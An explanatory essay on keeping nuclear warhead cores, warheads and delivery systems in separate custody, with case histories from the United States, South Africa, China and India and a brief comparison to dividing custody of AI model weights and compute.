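# Storing nuclear warheads apart from their delivery systems, and dividing custody of AI models in the same way

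## What separate storage is and how it can control use

Separate storage means keeping nuclear warheads, or parts of them, away from the missiles, aircraft and submarines that would carry them. Some nuclear-armed states store nearly all their weapons this way, while others do so only with a reserve. Separate storage makes accidents and theft less likely, and it can also determine who can use a weapon. If different organizations hold the parts, nobody can use the weapon until each organization has handed over or fitted its part.

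Separate storage can divide a bomb and the aircraft that carries it among three organisations. Koithara's *Managing India's Nuclear Forces* describes a similar arrangement for India. A civilian atomic energy agency holds the nuclear material that goes at the centre of the bomb, a weapons laboratory holds the rest of the bomb, and an air force holds the aircraft. If the head of government orders an attack, the air force can fuel the aircraft and brief the pilot, but it has no bomb to load. The order must also reach the agency, whose staff have to open a vault and send the material to a meeting point, and the laboratory, whose staff have to bring the rest of the bomb there and fit the material into it. Only then can the air force load the bomb and fly. If the agency's director refuses to release the material, the laboratory has only a casing full of ordinary explosive, so the agency can veto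 the attack without any law giving it that power. The bomb also can't be completed if the director has been killed and can't release the material, or if a bombed bridge stops the truck from delivering it.

### The parts of a weapon and the states they can be in

The core, or pit, of a nuclear warhead contains the fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium). In *Pakistan*, a survey of that country's arsenal, Mian describes the core as a hollow shell in which the explosive chain reaction takes place. The non-nuclear assembly surrounds the core and includes conventional explosives and the detonators that set them off. The core and assembly together make a complete warhead, and the delivery system is the missile, aircraft or submarine that takes the warhead to its target.

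A warhead with its core removed can at worst produce a conventional explosion. The core cannot explode by itself, and Koithara adds that it is easier to move and protect than the much larger warhead. A complete warhead in a depot, by contrast, contains everything needed for a nuclear explosion and lacks only a means of delivery. Some warheads are designed as integrated units with no separable core, so the weapon can be divided only between the warhead and the delivery system.

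Analysts have a vocabulary for how close a warhead is to use.

| State | Where things are | What people must still do before use |
|---|---|---|
| Disassembled | Core in one store, other components in another | Fit the core, then load the warhead |
| De-mated | Warhead, whole or in parts, away from its delivery system | Transport the warhead and load it |
| De-mated at the same base | Warhead in a bunker near its aircraft or missile | Load it after a short drive |
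| Mated | Warhead on its delivery system | Give the order, and any code |
| Deployed | Warhead on a missile, or at a base with operational forces | Anything from loading to nothing but the order |

These labels overlap. A disassembled warhead is normally de-mated as well, and "deployed" is a counting category that can include both mated and de-mated warheads. The category comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose yearbook estimates the world's arsenals. In the 2026 edition, *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 300 American weapons in storage at bomber bases as deployed because the bombers are there too, so a deployed warhead is not necessarily mated. It counts Russia's roughly 1,800 non-strategic warheads, which are for shorter-range and battlefield systems, as stored, although some of the depots are near operational bases.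 The drive from bunker to launcher may be no longer for these warheads than for the American weapons.

By the same estimates, military stockpiles contained about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, of which 4,012 were deployed and 5,733 stored. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads were on ballistic missiles at high alert. Most of the world's usable warheads are therefore in storage, but storage restrains use only if it covers the weapons a state would use first. The United States had some 1,930 warheads in storage and 1,770 deployed, and storing the reserve does not restrain the use of a missile that already carries its warhead. Pakistan, Israel and North Korea had no deployed warheads in these estimates. China had perhaps 34 deployed out of 620 and India perhaps 12 out of 190, though Kristensen and Korda consider both figures quite uncertain. In these five states, separate storage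 could in principle control the use of all or nearly all of the arsenal.

### Authority, custody and capability

Authority is the right to order use, custody is possession of a needed part, and capability is the physical means to carry out the use, whether or not the rules allow it. People commonly say "control" for all three, though different people often hold them. In the example of the three-part bomb, the head of government has authority but holds no part. Each organization has custody of a part, but none has the capability to use the bomb alone.

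A British missile submarine on patrol is close to the opposite case. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it carries about 40 warheads, already mounted on their missiles, and the crew can launch them without a code from ashore. The prime minister has the authority to order a launch, but the crew are able to carry one out at any time, so preventing misuse depends on their discipline.

Two countries can also divide custody, with one holding the bombs and the other the aircraft. About 100 to 120 American nuclear bombs are thought to be at air bases in European NATO countries. Several of those countries would deliver the bombs with their own aircraft, but the US Air Force keeps custody of the bombs. The host nation's pilots have the aircraft and training but do not have a bomb until the Americans release one, even though it may be only a few hundred metres away.

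Distance and custody are separate questions. Mian cites reports that Pakistan keeps warheads in component form, with all the components at military bases, though little about this is public. If one organization runs every store, it can bring the parts together on its own order, however far apart they are. The word "custodian" should therefore be kept for an organization that holds a part and can withhold it. A civilian agency that holds a warhead's core may be unable to withhold it if the soldiers guarding its vault belong to the force that wants the core.

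### Withholding a code and withholding an object

Many states also control weapons with locks. The best known type, the permissive action link, prevents a weapon from being armed until somebody enters the right code. The crew can then have the whole weapon, mated and ready, but cannot use it because the leadership withholds the code.

Separate storage withholds a physical object, such as a warhead's nuclear core, rather than a code. Leaders can send a code across a continent by radio in seconds, but a core has to travel by road or air, and the enemy may be attacking the roads and airfields. Theft of a core is easier to notice because the core is then missing from its vault, whereas a thief can copy a code and leave the original in place. Once a code is out, the leadership must change it to restore control, but it can bring a core back from a forward base.

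Coded locks and separate storage also fail differently. People who hold a locked weapon have every part of it, so it is protected only as long as they cannot get past the lock. If they hold an assembly without a core, they would have to obtain fissile material, which is the hardest part of any nuclear weapon to get. However, locks, unlike separation, allow a force to stay dispersed and ready. A state may reasonably use both, since the lock remains a barrier after assembly, when separation no longer offers any protection.

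### Always and never

Whether delay is an advantage depends on what one fears. The American political scientist Peter Feaver gave the problem its usual name, the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the proper authority orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Arceneaux (2015), in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations*, draws on Feaver's 1992 book *Guarding the Guardians* to explain what each requirement involves.

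The "always" half requires that the weapons and their links to the leadership survive an attack long enough for the state to retaliate. An enemy might try to destroy the weapons (preemption) or the command centres (decapitation). The "never" half covers accidents, whether from careless handling or faulty design, and unauthorized use, in which military personnel act without the leadership's permission. Arceneaux writes that unauthorized use may occur when a person or faction subverts the chain of command for their own ends, or when a field commander in a crisis comes to believe that only nuclear weapons can prevent defeat. Feaver also lists use by a third party, which Arceneaux leaves out because it plays little part in Feaver's work on new nuclear states.

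Separation helps against all of these "never" dangers because the person who blunders, plots or panics does not have a working weapon. An assembly that falls off a truck has no core in it. A plotter in the air force needs accomplices in the agency and the laboratory. A desperate commander has a launcher without a warhead, and a thief gets only one part.

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose that each of three custodians would join an improper attempt one time in a hundred, and would carry out a proper order in time 98 times in a hundred. If they decide independently, the chance that all three join the improper attempt is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the chance that all three carry out the proper order is 0.98³, or about 94 per cent. Requiring all three custodians instead of one therefore makes improper use ten thousand times less likely, but raises the risk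 that a proper order fails from 2 per cent to about 6 per cent.

The trade-off is this favourable only if the custodians act independently. If all three receive the same false report, or admire the same general, they will tend to act together, and the chance of improper use rises back towards one in a hundred. The calculation also leaves out shared weaknesses that could prevent authorised use, such as a single meeting point that one enemy missile could destroy. A government that fears a sudden attack more than it fears its own officers may reject the arrangement even at these odds.

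Arceneaux places such choices on a spectrum. At the assertive end, political leaders keep control of the weapons, and at the delegative end, lower commanders have it. Separation is mainly an instrument of assertive control, but a state can move along the spectrum. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications) observes that some states cannot accept the risk of their force failing in the worst case, which may lead them to change their arrangements as a crisis unfolds. A state that keeps its weapons apart in peacetime and assembles them in a crisis is protected against unauthorized use for most of the year, but gives up that protection when commanders are most likely to be frightened.

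### Finding out who can refuse

A sufficient group is a set of custodians who together hold everything needed for use. Listing every sufficient group in an arrangement shows who can stop use by refusing. Only custodians who appear in every group can do so, because any group that doesn't include a custodian can proceed without them.

For the bomb in three parts, every sufficient group must include the agency, the laboratory and the air force, so each of them can veto its use. Suppose the air force asks for one spare core at its own base, to save time in an emergency. If it gets one, the laboratory and the air force become a sufficient group by themselves. The agency loses its veto over one bomb, which may be all that anyone wants, even if it still holds every other core in the country.

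Two custodians can have unequal control over a weapon, as with the American bombs in Europe. The US Air Force and a host air force together form a sufficient group, but the US Air Force is also a sufficient group alone, because American aircraft can carry the same bomb. A host government can therefore keep its own pilots out of a nuclear attack, but its refusal does not stop the United States from using the bomb.

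The list of sufficient groups has to reflect what people could do, even if the rules forbid it. With a code lock, the crew and the holder of the code together form a sufficient group. If the crew could defeat the lock in a week, they would be a sufficient group on their own after that week, so a list is valid only for a stated length of time. If the army could seize the agency's vault in an afternoon, the army should be listed as if it already had the core.

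Some arrangements deliberately give no single custodian a veto. A rule may set a threshold, such as requiring any six of nine custodians to agree. There are 84 different groups of six, and each custodian belongs to only 56 of them, so the others can always act without any one custodian. Blocking use takes four refusals, because only five custodians then remain. This rule gives up some protection against misuse so that the system still works when three custodians are dead, unreachable or unwilling to agree.

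The same test applies to AI models, for which several writers have proposed divided custody. A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine what it does, and compute is the chips and data centres used to train or run it. Anyone with readable weights and enough compute can run the model, so a sufficient group must have both between them. If the weights are encrypted, the group also needs the key, which is the secret data that makes them readable again. Listing the sufficient groups is harder than it is for a bomb, because someone can copy a file of weights and leave the original untouched, whereas a bomb's core is in only one vault at a time. Each stray copy may create a sufficient group that the official custodians don't know about.

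## Where to divide a weapon: American, South African and Chinese practice

A government that wants to store its weapons in parts must decide where to divide them. It can remove the core from the warhead or keep the warhead away from the missile. The choice affects how long reassembly takes, how many organizations can hold a part, and which later changes in technology will undo the arrangement. The United States once kept the cores of its bombs with a civilian agency. South Africa stored the separated parts of a handful of bombs within one state company, and China has kept its warheads apart from its missile units for decades.

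### The United States: cores in civilian hands

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the development, manufacture and custody of American nuclear weapons to a new Atomic Energy Commission of five full-time civilian members. Congress had rejected a rival bill that would have let serving officers sit on the agency's governing board and run its daily operations. The Army's wartime bomb project handed over its stockpile in the last weeks of 1946. Feaver traces the origin of assertive civilian control to this law in *Guarding the guardians*.

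The armed forces spent the next decade trying to get the weapons back. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a declassified study by the Pentagon's Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes the dispute. Censors blacked out many of its numbers and place names, but most of the dates and arguments remain.

The Act allowed the president to direct the Commission to deliver weapons or fissile material to the armed forces whenever he thought national defence required it. The commissioners could refuse a general but had no legal right to refuse the president, so civilian custody was a barrier to any use he had not ordered. If he did order an attack, the Commission's part in it would cause a delay, which became the armed forces' main complaint.

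The first bombs suited divided custody because they were already kept in pieces. When the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, briefed President Truman in April 1947, the United States had about 13 weapons, none of them assembled, and no teams competent to assemble them. These early bombs were large spheres of conventional explosive with a removable core, which the Americans called a nuclear capsule. Technicians opened the sphere, put the capsule in the middle and closed it, and in some models the aircrew could do this in flight. The capsule was small enough to travel alone on a fast transport aircraft, while the rest of the bomb weighed several tonnes.

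At first the Commission held both parts. General Kenneth Nichols, head of the Armed Forces Special Weapons Project, the joint military organization that trained the assembly crews, argued against this in May 1948. He said that the bombs had to be available in an emergency under a single military command, and that the men who would use them in battle needed experience handling, assembling and repairing them. In a memorandum he drafted, he added that when two masters control one function, something essential may go undone through confusion rather than ill will. Norris Bradbury, the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, thought the bombs were too complicated for the military to look after. He also wanted his own experts to keep inspecting them, because the inspections showed how to improve the design.

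Training could resolve Bradbury's doubts about competence, and by 1950 it had. The objection to two masters was harder to meet because divided custody is meant to leave the weapon unusable if the second master does nothing. A government has to decide whether it wants that, however good the training is.

Truman kept the atomic stockpile in civilian custody during the Berlin crisis. The Soviet Union had blockaded the city in June 1948, and he had sent B-29 bombers to England and West Germany while the bombs stayed in the United States. His defense secretary, James Forrestal, formally asked for custody of the stockpile on 21 July. Three days later Truman declared publicly that custody of atomic weapons was a proper function of the civil authorities. In his written reply to Forrestal he also cited the close connection between custody and weapons research, the efficiency of the existing system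 and the general world situation. The military and the Atomic Energy Commission then rehearsed and revised their plans for an emergency transfer, to reduce the delay that separate custody would cause.

The Commission had less control over the weapons than its legal title suggests. In 1948 the military's liaison committee listed the duties of custody as accounting for the weapons, guarding, inspecting and repairing them, and making them available for training and scientific study. By 1950 military personnel did much of this work under the Commission's supervision. At one permanent depot, Site Baker, the Commission had 11 employees and the armed forces had about 500 people, including some 200 security staff. At least one commissioner came to think the Commission's custody was "an empty concept".

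The Commission's eleven civilians at Site Baker could not have kept the bombs from 500 servicemen by force, so the Commission barely qualified as a custodian if a custodian must be physically able to withhold its part. But its staff could make a seizure unmistakable, because officers who took a bomb without the president's order would have had to push federal officials aside and break the law in front of witnesses. That might well deter a commander who was unsure of his authority, though probably not one who had already decided to mutiny.

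### How the military obtained the cores

The removable capsule allowed the government to send most of a bomb abroad without giving the armed forces a nuclear weapon. In June 1950 Truman transferred 90 non-nuclear assemblies of the Mark 4 bomb to the military for training. After the Korean War began that month, he approved storing more assemblies in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier, which sailed for the Mediterranean in September with eleven of them. The capsules stayed with the Commission in the United States, and aircraft would fly them overseas once the president approved.

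The military wanted this partly because it was short of transport aircraft. Moving the heavy assemblies in advance left only the capsules to fly out in a crisis, so the first attacks could come sooner. Even so, a transport aircraft of the time, flying at perhaps 450 kilometres an hour, would have needed about 21 hours in the air to cover the roughly 9,500 kilometres from California to Guam. Fuel stops, the handover from the Commission and fitting the capsule would have added to that.

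The first operational transfer of cores took place in 1951. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked Truman for a small number of nuclear weapons. Gordon Dean, who had succeeded Lilienthal at the Commission, somehow heard of the request and telephoned the White House. Truman had already decided to approve it when he met Dean on 6 April. He made General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, his personal representative for custody of the weapons, which went to Guam in late June. Dean left the meeting with only an impression that Truman would involve the Commission and the State Department in any discussion of using them.

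In the spring of 1951, the Commission and the liaison committee jointly proposed providing a core for every assembly overseas. The Chiefs rejected this as "untimely", but in December they complained that divided responsibility was harming the country. On 10 September 1952, Truman approved new principles under which the Defense Department would have custody of all weapons outside the continental United States, and of as many inside it as readiness required, while the Commission would keep the rest.

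Truman still resisted sending more parts abroad. The armed forces had assured him that they could fly components out promptly. He replied that, if they were not exaggerating, the deployments already authorized should be enough for any plan he knew of. He was also inclined to think that securing the non-nuclear parts mattered as much as securing the fissile material. The Chiefs answered that enemy action, poor communications and logistical problems would delay joining the parts in the first days of a war. Neither side could prove its case without a war, but Truman's reply did not address the risk that an airlift that worked well in peacetime exercises might fail if the airfields were under attack.

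President Eisenhower settled the matter largely in the Chiefs' favour. On 20 June 1953 he approved sending cores to ships and to bases where the United States could act without another government's consent. He required that no location have more cores than assemblies. The first cores sent under this authorization went to Guam and to carriers in the Atlantic and Pacific.

The matching rule prevented a surplus of cores from building up abroad, but a ship could now have a core for every assembly, with the same service holding both. Keeping the core out of the bomb still guarded against accidents, but civilians could no longer exercise a veto by withholding a part.

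### Why sealed-pit weapons ended this form of separation

In the second half of the 1950s, American designers moved to sealed-pit weapons, in which the factory permanently closes the core inside the explosive. There is then no capsule for the crew to insert or for a civilian agency to keep. The weapon can be smaller and lighter, and it is ready at once. This is a large advantage in a missile warhead or an air-defence rocket, where nobody is on board to insert a core in flight.

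A civilian custodian of sealed weapons has to hold either the whole warhead or nothing. Removing a sealed core means taking the warhead apart in a factory, so no one can restore the old arrangement by taking the cores out in peacetime and refitting them in a crisis. Kristensen and Korda report nearly 20,000 plutonium pits in storage at the Pantex Plant in Texas, where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. Those pits are about as separate from a delivery system as a core can be, but they are no use as a reserve for a crisis that lasts a week.

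The core of a sealed weapon is always in place, so the weapon's design also has to protect against accidents. An explosion that starts at one point, as it might in a fire or a crash, must not compress the core enough to set off a nuclear reaction.

The Defense Department gained full custody of all weapons at the services' storage sites in 1959. The long argument over the rest of the stockpile ended in 1966 and 1967. Sealed pits were only part of the reason, because the president had begun handing over cores while they were still removable. But sealed pits made the change very hard to reverse, since a later president who wanted civilians to keep the cores would have needed a stockpile of weapons with removable cores.

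A custodian can still withhold some other component of a sealed weapon, as the United States did at home. In January 1969 the National Guard, which belongs to the individual states, manned more than half of the active air-defence units in the continental United States. Some of these units had nuclear-armed Nike Hercules missiles. The guardsmen were not Defense Department employees, so they could not have custody of the warheads. According to the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), a separate custodial detachment at each site controlled access to the warhead's arming plug. Fitting a plug takes far less time than bringing a capsule across an ocean, but a plug is probably a weaker barrier because a skilled technician might be able to imitate one.

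### South Africa: one company and four approvals

South Africa built a few nuclear bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Unlike the American bombs with capsules, they were gun-type weapons, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium down a barrel into another. Each piece is too small to sustain an explosive chain reaction, but the two together are large enough. In the late 1970s South African scientists tested such a device at Building 5000 of the Pelindaba nuclear centre. The uranium briefly sustained a chain reaction, which they took as proof that the design would work.

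This design can be divided in a way that an implosion bomb cannot, because its fissile material is already in two pieces. If the front section goes into one vault and the rear section into another, each with its own uranium, neither vault holds a complete weapon. It is less certain that this protects the uranium from theft. A vault that contains the front sections of several bombs may hold more than one bomb's worth of uranium, though a thief would have to rework the metal to use it.

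According to the *South Africa Nuclear Overview* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the state arms company, Armscor, drew on American practice and stored the weapons' nuclear and delivery components separately. Staff could join the two only after four approvals, and the president held one of the authorization codes.

The procedure required four approvals, but Armscor stored both kinds of component, so its own staff were best placed to bring them together improperly. The president's power to prevent this depended on what his code did. If it opened a vault or a lock, nobody could reach the component it secured without him, and he in effect held part of the weapon. If it only proved to the staff that an order was genuine, they could have ignored the procedure and joined the sections anyway. The same goes for the other three approvals.

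Requiring four people also makes a proper order more likely to fail. If each person has a 98 per cent chance of carrying out a proper order in time (the invented figure used earlier) and their failures are independent, all four succeed about 92 per cent of the time (0.98⁴). South Africa could accept this risk more easily than the United States, which feared a sudden attack by a nuclear-armed opponent and wanted its bombers to strike within hours of an order.

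The arrangement was never tested by a new generation of weapons. The bombs no longer existed when international inspectors arrived in 1991. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, a large stock of weapon-grade uranium metal made the inspectors suspicious. It was held by the country's civilian Atomic Energy Corporation at Pelindaba, 25 kilometres west of Pretoria.

### China: warheads kept away from the missile units

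China divides the weapon between the warhead and the missile. The analyst Mark Stokes described the system in a 2010 paper, quoted by Arms Control Wonk in *China's Centralized Warhead Storage* (2010). The Central Military Commission, the Communist Party's highest military body, kept strict control of the warheads through a centralized storage and handling system. In peacetime, the Second Artillery, the military branch responsible for land-based missiles, managed that system separately from the rest of its forces. Stokes attributed this special treatment of the warheads to their political importance and the possible consequences of an accident or unauthorized use.

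A missile brigade under this system has launchers, missiles and trained crews but no warheads. Kristensen and Korda report that the great majority of the warheads are in central and regional storage sites, and that China has long had specific procedures for loading them in a crisis. The handling units therefore have to bring the warheads to the launchers, in some cases from a distant central site. A brigade commander who wanted to launch without permission would need the cooperation of people outside his unit, who answer to a different chain of command.

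The handling units and the missile brigades nevertheless belong to the same service, called the Rocket Force since the end of 2015. Separating them protects mainly against a commander at brigade or base level. Anyone who can command both could bring warheads and missiles together, so China has to rely on the Central Military Commission's own supervision of the warheads to guard against a conspiracy at the top of the service.

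Some Chinese units may no longer store warheads apart from their missiles. The US Defense Department has indicated that a few mobile missile battalions may now carry warheads during peacetime exercises. It also reports that China has begun near-continuous submarine patrols, and American officials have privately told Kristensen and Korda that a submarine on such a patrol may have nuclear warheads aboard. According to the department, China had loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields by 2025, but there is no public evidence that those missiles have nuclear warheads.

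SIPRI's estimate of China's deployed warheads rests partly on these American assessments. It rose from 24 in January 2025 to 34 in January 2026, while the estimated stockpile grew from about 600 to 620, so the deployed share went from 4 per cent to between 5 and 6 per cent. A Chinese missile submarine has 12 missiles, which Kristensen and Korda count as having one warhead each, so one fully armed submarine would account for more than a third of the 34. The estimate is so uncertain that an increase of ten is weak evidence of change by itself. The move to patrols and alert drills is better evidence because several kinds of activity indicate the same change. But the claim that real warheads are involved comes from American officials, and China has not confirmed it.

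If China is changing its practice, new delivery systems and sensors are a likely reason. A submarine on patrol can use only the warheads it loaded in port. Solid-fuelled missiles in silos can launch quickly, but only if their warheads are already fitted. China is also building an early-warning system. The Defense Department says it can detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. Such a missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a government that wants to fire back before it lands can't keep the necessary warheads in a mountain depot several hours away.

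### Time, organizations and changes in design

| | United States, 1950–51 | South Africa | China, traditional practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the cut lies | Between the core and the rest of the bomb | Between nuclear and delivery components | Between the warhead and the missile |
| Who holds the parts | Civilian commission; armed forces | Armscor | Warhead-handling units and missile units of one service |
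| Work needed before use | Fly the core overseas, fit it and load the bomb | Obtain four approvals, join the parts and load the bomb | Bring the warhead forward and mount it |
| What undid or strained it | Transfers of cores, then sealed pits | End of the programme | Submarines, silos and early warning |

Where a weapon is divided affects the time needed to ready it less than one might expect. In 1950 an American capsule took most of a day to reach Guam, but once capsules were kept aboard the same ship as the bombs, a crew could fit one quickly, even though the design had not changed. In South Africa the distances were short, so much of the delay would have come from finding four people and getting their approval. China's delay depends on how far each warhead is from its launcher and whether the route is open, so it may vary a good deal between brigades.

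Only the American arrangement divided a weapon between independent organizations, which is probably part of why it did not last long. The armed forces always had a reason to ask for the cores, each international crisis gave them a new argument, and a president could grant the request with a signature. Armscor and the Second Artillery had no outside custodian to lobby against, so their arrangements did not face comparable pressure. Those arrangements also offered less protection, because the head of a single organization had authority over all the parts.

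Dividing a weapon inside the warhead is possible only as long as designers keep making warheads with removable cores. Anyone who wants to preserve this division has to take part in decisions about weapon design and accept heavier weapons that take longer to prepare. Separating the warhead from the missile works with both sealed and removable cores, which helps to explain why China could keep the practice for decades while it modernized its arsenal. But decisions about missiles, submarines and warning systems can end this separation, and governments usually make those decisions for other reasons. For example, a state that sends a missile submarine on nuclear patrol gives up separation for the warheads aboard.

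## Dividing custody between organizations: India

Indian civilians seem to have kept custody of the cores for decades, whereas American civilians lost it within a few years. The Department of Atomic Energy (DAE) reportedly holds the cores through the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC) in Mumbai, which develops and produces all Indian nuclear weapons. The Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), a group of laboratories under the defence ministry, reportedly holds the non-nuclear assemblies. The army, navy and air force have the missiles, submarines and aircraft. Since 2003 a joint military headquarters, Strategic Forces Command (SFC), has managed these forces for nuclear missions.

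No published official document describes this division. *Command and Control of Nuclear Weapons in India* (Ramana and Borja, 2019) takes it from a 2014 article by the political scientist Gaurav Kampani and describes it as a historical practice that may be changing. Koithara, a retired vice admiral, wrote in 2012 that the DAE and DRDO had custody of the bombs and warheads. He also warned that nobody outside very small official circles knew authoritatively how India ran its nuclear operations, and that people who wanted to improve their institutions' image spread a good deal of misinformation. The division therefore probably existed in the 1990s and 2000s, but is less certain after that.

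### What each organization could do without the others

Ashley Tellis, an analyst at the American research institute RAND, concluded in 2001 that none of the DAE, the DRDO and the armed forces could launch a nuclear weapon alone. He didn't consider two of them acting together, but they would normally lack something they needed too. Each organization can therefore prevent use by refusing to take part, as with the three-part bomb described earlier.

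The DRDO and the DAE might at times be able to launch a nuclear weapon without the armed forces. The DRDO develops India's missiles, so it may sometimes have a test missile and people who know how to fire it, and the DAE could supply the core. This is a remote possibility, but the pair belongs on the list of sufficient groups.

The prime minister holds none of the parts, so divided custody alone would not stop the three organizations from using a weapon without his permission if they all agreed to do it. The safeguard is that they are unlikely to agree, partly because they answer to different superiors. The DAE has always been under the prime minister's personal charge, while the DRDO and the armed forces come under the defence ministry.

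A custodian also has to be able to keep its part from people who want to take it. Gurmeet Kanwal, a retired Indian brigadier who wrote before the SFC existed, reported that the Central Industrial Security Force guarded the nuclear laboratories and the Defence Security Corps guarded the DRDO's establishments. The Central Industrial Security Force was a civilian force of the central government, so soldiers who came to BARC for a core without permission would have had to confront another armed branch of the state. The Defence Security Corps, a defence ministry force made up mainly of retired soldiers on new contracts, was probably a weaker barrier against the army, since many of its members had served in it.

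The DAE also has less control over a core while it is being transported. The army provided the logistics when cores were moved from BARC to the Pokhran desert for the nuclear tests of May 1998. Once a core is in an army convoy, the DAE can withhold it only if its own people are there and the soldiers respect their refusal. Kanwal wanted the army to take over both guarding and transport, because a single agency would coordinate them better. He would have left the DAE with joint custody of the cores, but its veto would have depended largely on the goodwill of the soldiers guarding and moving them.

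### How far the division was deliberate

India's nuclear programme was wholly civilian for its first decade and a half, so scientists were already running it when the question of weapons arose. After China's first nuclear test in 1964, the government quietly allowed scientists led by Homi Bhabha to develop the technology for warheads, according to a history published by the Carnegie Endowment (2016). The DRDO joined later, and the armed forces were not involved. Koithara also attributes their absence to the poor relationship between politicians and officers after independence, which had already reduced the military's role in security policy. Up to this point, divided control could have arisen without anyone planning it, because each organization kept what it had made or already operated.

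India kept its military out of much of its nuclear program. Kanwal reports that the army only dug the shafts and provided logistics for the tests, and that he knew of only one recorded consultation with a service chief. Air Chief Marshal S. K. Mehra said that he had joined the work on delivery some time in 1986. The civilians had drawn up detailed instructions for a nuclear war, but according to a 1998 article by Kampani, quoted by Ramana and Borja, they had apparently not told the military how many weapons India might have or how it would use them in such a war.

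V. S. Arunachalam, a former head of the DRDO, described these instructions to the American political scientist Stephen Rosen. He said that if a nuclear explosion destroyed New Delhi, a certain commander would go to a safe, open a book and follow it step by step from the first page. Even if the book gave him authority, the commander would have needed the scientists' cooperation to obtain a weapon, unless they had already delivered the parts. He might not have known which of them were alive.

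V. P. Singh, prime minister in 1989 and 1990, called it "scary" that the matter lay between the prime minister and his scientific adviser, with no procedure for deciding what to do if someone attacked Delhi. He asked Arun Singh, a former junior defence minister, to recommend a system. Arun Singh found that neither BARC nor the DRDO knew the state of the other's work, and that the service chiefs still had no briefing on India's capability. His committee proposed including the chiefs in decisions and dividing warhead assembly among many agencies to guard against misuse. But it reported to a caretaker government, which by convention could not take major decisions.

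P. V. Narasimha Rao, prime minister from 1991 to 1996, later gave similar instructions to the DRDO's head, A. P. J. Abdul Kalam. Kalam was to store cores at several sites instead of only at BARC, arrange for people to join them to their assemblies as quickly as possible, and keep the command to use them under civilian control. At least three agencies would have to work together to prepare a bomb for launch.

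This is the best evidence that India meant the division as a control, but it is second-hand. Kanwal takes it from a book by the journalist Raj Chengappa, who quoted V. P. Singh and Arun Singh by name. Rao's instructions are known only from Chengappa's account, and no published document confirms them. If the account is right, Indian leaders inherited a division and then decided to keep it as a safeguard. The arrangement alone can't show that intent, because Rao required three agencies and three were already involved. The committee's reasoning is stronger evidence, because it explicitly cited concern about misuse as the reason for dividing the work.

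Rao's instruction to disperse the cores also made them harder to control. Dispersal would keep an enemy from destroying all the cores by attacking one site, but the DAE's leaders would have to watch several vaults instead of one, and a conspirator would need to win over the staff of only one site.

### The Nuclear Command Authority and physical custody

The Prime Minister's Office (2003) published India's formal chain of nuclear authority in a one-page statement on 4 January 2003. The Nuclear Command Authority has two councils. The Political Council, under the prime minister, is the only body that can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The Executive Council, under the national security adviser, provides advice and carries out the Political Council's directives. The government also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation and the appointment of a commander for the Strategic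 Forces Command (SFC) to "manage and administer all Strategic Forces". The Arms Control Association noted at the time that it was unclear whether this structure was new or had already existed in secret.

Official texts differ on whether the prime minister needs the other ministers' agreement. A 1999 draft, which the association published as *India's Draft Nuclear Doctrine*, gave the prime minister or designated successors the authority to release weapons. The 2003 statement gives it to the Political Council. In their 2017 Joint Doctrine, which Ramana and Borja quote, the armed forces describe the council as the only body that can take nuclear decisions, but reserve final authorization for the prime minister alone. On that reading, other ministers can advise against an attack but can't veto it.

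An order for retaliation would go from the Political Council to the Executive Council and then to the SFC. Under the reported division, the DAE and DRDO would also have to release their parts, and Koithara writes that the command channels ran through both agencies as well as the military. The 2003 statement gives neither agency a right to refuse. Their position resembles that of the American Atomic Energy Commission, which could physically hold up a presidential order but had no legal right to. The Indian statement also does not specify who holds cores or assemblies, so it neither confirms nor rules out the reported division.

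The armed forces' Joint Doctrine is harder to reconcile with civilian custody, because it states that the SFC "controls all of India's nuclear warheads and delivery systems". The scientists may have handed over the warheads by the time the doctrine was published, or the SFC may control their use only after the scientists release them. The doctrine also lists experts from the atomic energy establishment and the DRDO among the SFC's staff. These experts could be the custodians, working inside a military headquarters, if they still take orders from their own departments. But if they take orders from the SFC's commander, the scientists have lost their veto even though they still handle the parts.

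The government later added supervision to this structure. In a 2013 speech, Shyam Saran, a retired diplomat who had chaired the government's National Security Advisory Board, described a two-person rule for access to weapons and delivery systems. If the rule applies at each of the three custodians, at least six people would have to take part in any improper attempt. Saran also described a Strategic Armament Safety Authority, which reviews how India stores and transfers its weapons and works directly under the Nuclear Command Authority. This authority could notice that a core was in the wrong place, but it does not have custody of any cores.

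The post of Chief of Defence Staff, which the government created at the end of 2019, likewise changed who gives advice more than who has custody. Joseph (2003), in *India sets up Strategic Forces Command*, reported that the SFC would "as of now" answer to the chairman of the Chiefs of Staff Committee, a position that rotated among the service chiefs. By 2017 the SFC's commander also reported to the national security adviser. The Chief of Defence Staff is the committee's permanent chairman and the military adviser to the Nuclear Command Authority, which gives the armed forces a steadier voice in nuclear planning than they had long had. But the post does not include custody of any part of the weapons, so it does not change who holds a veto.

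### Whether shared management makes the force worse

Koithara calls the Indian system a "troika" of the DAE, the DRDO and the armed forces, and argues that it reduces effectiveness and accountability. In every other nuclear-armed state he considers, the armed forces manage the weapons under political supervision. In India, the armed forces had little say in policy and other organizations kept the warheads, even though the armed forces would carry out nearly all of a nuclear operation.

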